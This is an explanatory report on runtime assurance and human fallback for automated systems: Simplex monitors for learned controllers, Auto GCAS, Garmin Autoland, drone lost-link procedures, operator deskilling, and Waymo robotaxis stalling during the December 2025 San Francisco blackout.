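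Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's slide summary of the same title, Sha concluded that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on having a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose one program sorts lists quickly but is too complex to prove correct, while a slower one has been fully proven correct. A checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

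A monitor usually cannot tell whether a steering command is the right one, so Simplex checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that might take the system beyond what the simple controller can stabilise, and allows all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

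Automatic fallback works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must also run on time and work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. It does not have to do everything the complex software does, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to using Simplex with AI. The learned controller supplies the capability, and the monitor determines when it can control the machine.

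### The recoverable region

The monitor needs a definition of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller, if it took over at once, would keep the system safe from then on. A state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as position, speed and direction.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall 30 metres away has not crashed yet. If it needs more than 30 metres to stop, however, it has already left the recoverable region, and switching to the simple controller would only reduce the force of the crash. The monitor therefore has to look ahead:

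switch if the system could be outside the recoverable region by the next check

If the system starts inside the region and the monitor applies this rule at every check, the simple controller always takes over from a state it can handle. This holds however badly the complex controller behaves, so the method works even if that controller is a neural network that nobody can understand or predict. The method does depend on an accurate model of the machine and accurate measurements of its state.

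Finding the region can be difficult. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses mathematical proofs that a system under the simple controller cannot cross a given boundary. Another method, reachability analysis, calculates all the states the machine could reach from its present one. This calculation can take too much computing power to run many times a second, especially for machines with many moving parts.

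For a car that only has to brake in a straight line for a stationary obstacle, one formula is enough. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and they then slow it by 5 m/s every second:

clear distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.2 + 400 ÷ 10 = 44 metres

The monitor must switch before the clear distance falls below 44 metres. This threshold is 12 metres at 10 m/s and 96 metres at 30 m/s, so a monitor with one fixed distance would switch too late at high speed or needlessly at low speed.

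Those figures assume perfect sensors, continuous checks and dry brakes. The table adds one allowance at a time, all of them invented but plausible.

| Allowance | Extra metres | Switch at a measured distance of |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.0 |
| The obstacle may be 2 m closer than measured | 2.0 | 46.0 |
| The car may be going 1 m/s faster than measured | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 2.1 | 52.4 |
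| The brakes may achieve only 4 m/s² | 11.0 | 63.4 |

Small errors increase the distance by almost half, and weak brakes account for more of the increase than both sensor errors together. If the car's sensors reach only 60 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 19 m/s even on an empty road, because it cannot confirm that the road is clear for the distance it needs. Each allowance makes the car safer but also makes the monitor interrupt the better driver more often.

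### Laboratory tests with neural networks

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on two machines run by small neural networks. In both, the network and the safety software shared one chip, and a program called a hypervisor kept them separate. The monitor and the simple controller ran on the trusted side, and the network could reach the motors only through them.

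The first machine was an inverted pendulum. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds, which the monitor combines into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor checks the index every two milliseconds. It switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which stops the two from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back.

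The network's outputs took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, and the control cycle allowed only 4. A slower output would not necessarily have caused a fall, because the monitor also checks that new outputs are arriving. Runtime assurance can therefore protect against late as well as incorrect outputs from a learned controller.

The second machine was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor course. Its monitor measured distances every 100 milliseconds with lidar, a type of laser scanner. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed the network to drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one scan. In a simulated cyberattack, they raised the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s.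 The rover began to weave, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

These tests support the claim that a simple monitor can contain a misbehaving network. They reveal little about how often the monitor would fail, because Nesti and colleagues illustrate each test with a sample run and give no failure rate. The tests were also fairly easy, since the corridor had flat walls and no oncoming traffic, and the rover could always stop.

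### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft have used automatic fallback for much longer, although their complex controller is a human pilot. Pilots can pass out in tight turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. They also become disoriented or distracted and fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

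The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is close, it prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, and then gives control back. The pilot can override it.

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro recounts how a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn in 2016. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the automatic recovery system saved it. The instructor, in another jet, saw and understood the danger, but oversight was infeasible because he could only shout "recover" over the radio to a student who could not hear him.

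The system must meet three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that disrupted low flying or combat would be dangerous in itself, and pilots might well switch it off. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene, which leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

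In development tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 560. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

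A save can be hard to define. The Air Force counts three F-22 events as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In the first event, in 2016, a pilot diving towards the Gulf of Mexico heard the system's warning and pulled up unaided. In the one that Lockheed Martin counts, over Alaska in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down, and the software ended the dive about 2,600 feet above the ground.

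Counts of saves also leave out missed dangers and needless activations. A similar gap had already hurt the programme. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s on the basis of accident data, but the physician and pilot Pete Mapes found in 2003 that the data lacked denominators such as flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that a single technology could address more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft. Crash rates per flying hour with and without the system would be the best evidence of its benefit. The individual rescues are still persuasive, because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground had almost no other chance.

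Other air forces are adopting this system or similar ones. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that can take control of its F-16s if the pilot passes out.

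### Drones that lose their link

A drone's remote pilot cannot intervene once the radio link drops. Drones therefore have a lost-link procedure that starts automatically when the signal has been missing for a set time. A small drone typically hovers, lands where it is, or climbs to a preset height and flies back to its launch point. A larger one may follow a planned route to a place where it can circle or land, and air traffic controllers need to know that route in advance to keep other aircraft away.

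The recoverable region here depends largely on the battery. Suppose a drone can fly for 20 minutes, keeps two in reserve, and flies at 15 m/s in still air. With a 5 m/s wind behind it, the drone must turn back after six minutes, at 7.2 kilometres, because it will fly home against the wind at only 10 m/s. If the pilot waited until half of the usable charge had gone, at nine minutes, the drone would be 10.8 kilometres away and need 18 minutes to return, twice what the remaining usable charge allows. If the link drops when the drone is beyond the 7.2-kilometre point, the return procedure will run as designed, but the drone will still come down short of home.

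Returning is also unsafe if there is a crane in the way at the preset height, and it may be impossible if the drone cannot determine its position. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the control link, so the drone could lose contact with its operator and the ability to return at the same time. Landing immediately needs less navigation but may put the drone on a road or in a crowd. The operator has to choose the procedure for each flight before the link is lost, and the drone has to monitor its battery and the wind to check whether that procedure is still possible.

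### The first emergency use of Autoland

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Emergency Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time. The system is meant for when nobody on board can fly the aircraft. The Air Current reported that the system was inspired by a 1999 Learjet crash in which the cabin lost pressure, the pilots became incapacitated, and controllers could not reach them for almost four hours.

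The aircraft in 2025 was a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. It left Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m., according to Daleo in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The thin cabin air triggered a separate Garmin function, Emergency Descent Mode. This function takes the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, and Autoland then starts if the pilots do not intervene, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

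Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, based on factors including runway size, wind and rain, and planned a route there. On the way, a synthetic voice broadcast the aircraft's position, the words "pilot incapacitation", and the expected runway and landing time. The aircraft flew a wide circle southeast of the airport, lined up with the runway and landed at about 2:20 p.m. Autoland's standard sequence includes lowering the flaps and landing gear, braking to a stop and shutting down the engines.

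The pilots were conscious throughout and could have cancelled Autoland. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left it engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Thurber reported in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that the company also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored Autoland and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

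Autoland's message that the pilots were incapacitated was wrong, but it followed from the design. Garmin had designed the system to work if the pilots could do nothing. It had reacted to the cabin pressure and to the pilots leaving it engaged, and had no direct measure of whether they were conscious. One of the pilots said on the emergency frequency that they could not use any other, and someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and closed the airport to other traffic.

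The pilots' decision is hard to judge from outside. They had a serious problem of unknown cause, and leaving a working system on gave them time to watch for other problems. But the flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. Buffalo River invoked the rule that lets a pilot in command deviate from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The FAA opened an investigation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it was gathering information to decide whether to open one too. Neither appears to have published findings, so the only explanation of the pilots' reasons comes from their employer.

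### When the monitor misses the danger

A monitor can protect a system only from dangers its designers thought of and its sensors can detect. If the estimated recoverable region includes a state the simple controller cannot recover from, the monitor will let the system enter that state and then switch too late. Engineers therefore try to make the estimate smaller than the true region. Nesti and colleagues tested the edge of their estimate for a pendulum in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unrecoverable states inside it, but acknowledge that sampling cannot rule them out.

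Their monitor also checked only the current state, although their own reasoning implies that it should predict the next one. One bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the estimated region to beyond recovery before the next check. They used the current state because computing power was limited and the problem had never arisen in their experiments. That is probably acceptable for a pendulum on a bench, but the same shortcut in the braking example would remove two metres of margin.

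Damage can make a correct estimate of the region wrong, because a car with a burst tyre or an aircraft with a bent wing no longer behaves like the model engineers used to calculate it. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original Simplex design may therefore fail after physical damage, and propose a more robust version for software and physical faults that occur together.

The monitor may also depend on equipment that fails along with the main system. After a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, several commentators blamed the delay in installing it. Former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te cautioned that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer has failed (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026).

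The monitor is still useful, because without it the complex controller would have no protection. A monitor that catches nine dangers in ten substantially reduces accidents if dangers arise as often as before. The benefit shrinks if the operator responds by driving faster or using a less tested controller. The 90% detection rate also has to come from tests on dangers the designers did not choose, since they would tend to choose ones the monitor can detect.

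### What needless activations cost

Real dangers are rare, so even a good monitor may intervene mostly when it does not need to. If a vehicle meets a real danger once every 100,000 hours and its monitor triggers needlessly once every 1,000 hours, only about one activation in 100 is necessary. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, and people who have seen many false alarms may disable the monitor or ignore its warnings.

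A less sensitive monitor reduces these drawbacks but misses more dangers. Nesti and colleagues gave the rover smaller safety zones at the sides because larger ones would have stopped it repeatedly in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered this safe at the network's normal speed of up to 1 m/s. Another remedy is to improve the complex controller's behaviour near the boundary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one so that fewer situations require a switch.

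The risk a fallback adds also depends on what it replaces. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability for Autoland than for the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three sets of key equipment. It argued that a flight without a working pilot will probably end in disaster anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency landing system crashes once in 100 landings and that a healthy crew in the same emergency would crash once in 1,000. The system then prevents 99 crashes in 100 flights on which everyone is unconscious, but makes a crash ten times as likely if it replaces a healthy crew.

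The King Air's pilots fell between these cases because they could supervise the system and take over. Their supervision would reduce the added risk only if they noticed a fault early enough to recover from it. A system that starts automatically should probably meet a higher standard than one that a passenger would switch on only as a last resort, because it will sometimes start when capable pilots are at the controls. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that the company was learning from the event.

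Short interventions are easier to justify because they do less harm when they turn out to be unnecessary. Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for seconds and then gives it back, so an unneeded intervention loses the pilot some height advantage or spoils a manoeuvre. Autoland keeps control until the engines stop, and an unneeded landing can close an airport.

### Perception that nobody can verify

The 44-metre calculation is simple once the clear distance is known, but finding that distance may require the kind of AI that the trusted controller was supposed to avoid. If a neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian, both the main controller and the monitor could receive the same wrong distance, and even a perfectly verified braking program would then fail to brake.

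One solution is to simplify what the monitor has to detect. To trigger a stop, a car's monitor only needs to detect a solid object ahead, and the main controller can determine whether it is a child or a bin. The rover's monitor used only lidar distances and ignored the camera, whose images are harder to interpret and depend on the light. Auto GCAS uses a stored map, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. However, a map may lack a new tower, and a lidar-based monitor may react to a harmless plastic bag because lidar doesn't identify materials. Simpler perception therefore tends to reduce missed dangers but cause more needless stops.

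*Synergistic Simplex* tries to limit that trade-off by letting the learned and verified parts of perception cooperate, using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared faults. Cooperation could prevent some needless stops, but it also lets the unverified, learned part influence the verified one, so safety depends on how that influence is limited. The learned part's mistakes can only make the car more cautious if it may add obstacles but never remove them, whereas if it may cancel an obstacle that the lidar has detected, one mistake could let the car drive into it.

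### Tasks with no simple safe action

Runtime assurance works best when the simple controller has a simple task, such as braking, pulling up or balancing a rod. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems check for immediate dangers such as collisions. A vehicle can avoid every collision and still be unable to finish its task, for instance because it has used too much fuel or the only remaining route crosses a prohibited area. The paper proposes checking whether each high-level command leaves the rest of the mission possible. This catches some problems earlier, when the vehicle has more options, but it requires a model of the whole mission, which is much harder to verify than a braking formula.

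Where no automatic action is good enough, the monitor can call a person. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependability cage" for parcel-delivery vehicles, which checks that a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles and can transfer control to a remote operator. The monitor is automatic, but the fallback is still human oversight, so it is limited by people's time and attention. It also needs a fast, reliable radio link, which the paper assumes is available.

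In air traffic control, an instruction that is safe for one aircraft may endanger another, but it may still be possible to define a recoverable region in terms of time. An AI tool that plans routes could be allowed to issue an instruction only if all aircraft in the sector would then stay safely apart for ten minutes without further instructions. A simple program could check this from each aircraft's position, speed and cleared route, much as Sha's checker confirms that a list is in order without being able to sort it.

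Under this rule, aircraft would stay separated for up to ten minutes after the tool failed, while controllers assessed the situation. The rule would reduce capacity, because the tool could not use tight routes that depend on a further instruction two minutes later. Storms, wrong position data or a pilot who misheard an instruction could also shorten the ten minutes. The aircraft would still be flying when the time ran out, so controllers would have to be ready to separate them by then.

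## People as the fallback

Some automatic fallbacks only buy time until a person takes over, as the ten-minute margin between aircraft would. Many organisations go further and treat people as the whole plan, on the reasoning that staff did the work before the AI arrived and can do it again. That reasoning has five premises:

1. Someone is available to take over.
2. That person notices the failure in time.
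3. They still have the skill to do the job.
4. They have tools that work without the AI.
5. They are not needed everywhere at once.

The plan works only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 90% of failures, independently of the others, people would take over successfully in only about 59%. The conditions probably aren't independent, because a large outage can disable the staff's tools and multiply their work at the same time.

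### Being there and noticing

To be available, a person must be present, awake and free to act. In the UK's 2023 flight plan failure, the specialist engineer took more than three hours to reach the site. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the autopilot disconnected.

Someone who is present may still not notice a problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in automating a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asking the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

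An AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so there may be no obvious sign of a problem. In Shelby's example, a lender moves into a new group of customers whom its model scores inaccurately, and staff who could score them by hand see no reason to start.

Studies of automated driving remove most of this difficulty, because the car usually tells the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent.

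The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in a non-emergency. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in the average time from the larger review and about 770 metres in the slowest time from this study. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over.

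Most of these experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants expect something to happen. Drivers on real roads might react faster out of fear, or more slowly after months without having to take over. The experiments also mostly tested people who still drove manually on a regular basis, so they measured attention much more than loss of skill.

### Whether the skill is still there

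Bainbridge warned that operators lose both manual and mental skills without practice. A practised plant operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and makes the process swing above and below its target. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. She thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

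Taking over also demands more than ordinary manual work, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a failed machine has no such time to prepare. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation, in which people rarely have to intervene, may require the largest investment in operator training.

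Air France 447 is the best-known example of an abrupt handover. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost some of the software protections that normally prevent a stall. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigators, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

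The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. Holding the aircraft's normal attitude and thrust would probably have been enough to keep control, and other crews had kept control after losing their airspeed readings in cruise in much the same way. The handover was therefore feasible but not reliable, as the US nuclear regulator defines those terms.

It is less clear that the crew had lost a skill, because they may never have had the one they needed. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Their instruments were also misleading. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speed became valid again and the warning came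 back.

Evidence that AI itself erodes skill is newer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

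AI may not have caused all of the fall of about a fifth within three months. The study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. The centres also carried out many more examinations once AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors might explain part of the drop. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided beforehand, which suggests that something else had changed too. The study gives hospitals a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose or how quickly they could regain it.

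### Tools that work without the AI

A skilled person also needs working equipment. If a chemical plant lost its AI, the operators would normally still have their control screens, hardwired alarms, emergency stops and written procedures. They would lose the AI's recommended settings and its sorting of alarms, so they would face a longer list of alarms and have less idea of what normal looks like. Equipment is not enough if nobody knows how to use it, as NATS found at its second centre in 2023.

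Robotaxi companies instead rely on remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle from a distance without driving it. The assistant sees what the car's cameras show and might confirm that a lane is clear or suggest a way around an obstacle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, surveyed seven US companies and found that all of them use remote assistance. Waymo reported a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas.

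Delays that short matter little to a car waiting at a junction. It is a more serious weakness that the car and the assistant can each be wrong. All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Smith raises the opposite case of a car that rejects everything the assistant can offer, which would leave it stuck even with a perfect connection and an assistant available.

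### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company set up these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

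For several hours they seemed to work again. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At about 5 p.m., however, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

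The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the count cannot show how often a dark signal left a car stuck.

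*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of how the waiting affected other people. Crews sent to a fire in Chinatown found a Waymo blocking the street, and a dispatcher who called the company's hotline for emergency services was still on hold ten minutes later. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totalling more than two and a half hours, and one call lasted 53 minutes. That day, 911 calls were about 40% above average, mostly for reasons unrelated to robotaxis.

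The backlog doesn't explain every failure. At about 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo out of the way. The hotline had also failed before, during an emergency in June 2025. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

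In December the mayor again had to contact Waymo's chief executive directly. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces messages in which he sent her the locations of stuck cars. At 8:24 p.m. she confirmed that every reported location was clear, and apologised because her staff had cleared them before 7 p.m. without telling him. The people responsible for clearing the streets were therefore working from out-of-date information for over an hour.

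Waymo has since changed how the fleet handles outages. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert. A company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to send requests about dark signals. The company told city supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and begun ranking problems by urgency, but would not say when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

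### How a backlog builds

The surge followed a pattern common to call centres, hospitals and other services with queues. For example, if ten remote assistants share one queue and each request takes a minute on average, the team can answer ten requests a minute. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others.

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity in use | Average wait for an assistant |
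|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | Under 1 second |
| 8 | 80% | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9 minutes 38 seconds |
| More than 10 | Over 100% | Keeps rising |

The wait lengthens well before the team reaches its limit because random requests come in bunches. At five requests a minute, an assistant is nearly always free when a bunch arrives, but at 9.5, one bunch is often still waiting when the next arrives. A manager who sees the team coping at 80% of capacity may not realise that a fifth more work would push the average wait from seconds to minutes.

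Above ten requests a minute, the queue never catches up:

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes of overload

At 15 requests a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the latest to join will wait half an hour. If requests then fall to eight a minute, the backlog shrinks by only two a minute and takes another two and a half hours to clear. If requests had fallen to eight a minute after ten minutes instead, 50 cars would have been waiting and the backlog would have cleared in 25 minutes.

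Under the formula, the backlog grows without limit, though a real one stops growing only when every car in the area is waiting. Real queues can also get worse faster than the formula implies. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered the car at the back would have achieved nothing until somebody freed the car in front. He speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests might have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

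Nobody outside Waymo can run this calculation for its fleet. As of February, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to a Waymo blog post (2026). That may be ample on a normal day, but judging whether it is enough in a blackout requires knowing how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their assistants intervene.

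### What critics and regulators concluded

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He said Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

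The queue example supports him, since stopping a surge early shortens the recovery far more than it shortens the surge. But after a service is suspended, its cars still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot, or find somewhere to park that is safer than a live lane. The city received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Stopping earlier would also have deprived passengers of a way home while some trains were out of action. Waymo probably needed a limit at which staff would start withdrawing cars while the assistants still had spare capacity.

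Smith complains more broadly that companies and regulators had not planned for such an event, although he and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed assistants and lost communications, which an earthquake could cause at the same time. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A second team would help if the first lost power or its network, but it could not help cars that had lost their own connection.

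California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, when local emergency officials close an area, direct their cars out of it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the department restrict a company's fleet size.

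The 30-second rule covers calls from firefighters and police, not requests from cars. A company could comply by answering those calls promptly while its cars still waited for assistants. The department could address the cause of the backlog more directly by using its power to limit fleet size before an emergency.

The CPUC has been more cautious. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo in May how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, then approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that driving safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles and that local control should be addressed in a wider rulemaking. San Francisco had asked the commission to take up disaster planning early in that rulemaking, but the CPUC's *Track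 1A Decision* (2026), a ruling proposed in September, dealt with exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle design instead. Neither regulator appears to have published its own findings on why the cars stalled.

Waymo responded somewhat differently to a later emergency, when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Forecasters can predict storms, however, so this response is weak evidence of how the company would cope with an earthquake.

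### Testing the human path

Advocates of stronger human fallback say organisations must be able to demonstrate it. Their test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week. To pass, it would need enough staff, recent practice, tools that do not depend on the AI, and written rules for when to switch the AI off and who may do so.

Three days is long enough to expose problems that a short drill would miss. It covers nine eight-hour shifts, so a plant cannot pass by relying on its best crew, and workarounds that are tolerable for an hour may exhaust people by the second night. A useful test would record how long staff take to regain stable control, how many errors they make, and what share of them have ever worked with the AI off. One suggested target is for staff to show that a chemical unit is stable within 30 minutes. After the test, the AI would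 return only as an adviser, and operators would keep running the unit and compare the AI's advice with their own decisions.

The right test duration depends on the service. A hospital has to treat patients throughout an outage, so 72 hours is a sensible test. An air traffic centre that can stop departures mainly has to land the aircraft already flying, which takes hours. A robotaxi company should be able to get every car out of the way when most of them need help at once, but it doesn't need to carry passengers for three days without its software.

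San Francisco's transport agency proposed requiring companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and test them in tabletop and on-road exercises. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Koopman suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's own test sites, with city officials invited. Such exercises could have shown that the hotline and the assistants would be overloaded on the same evening.

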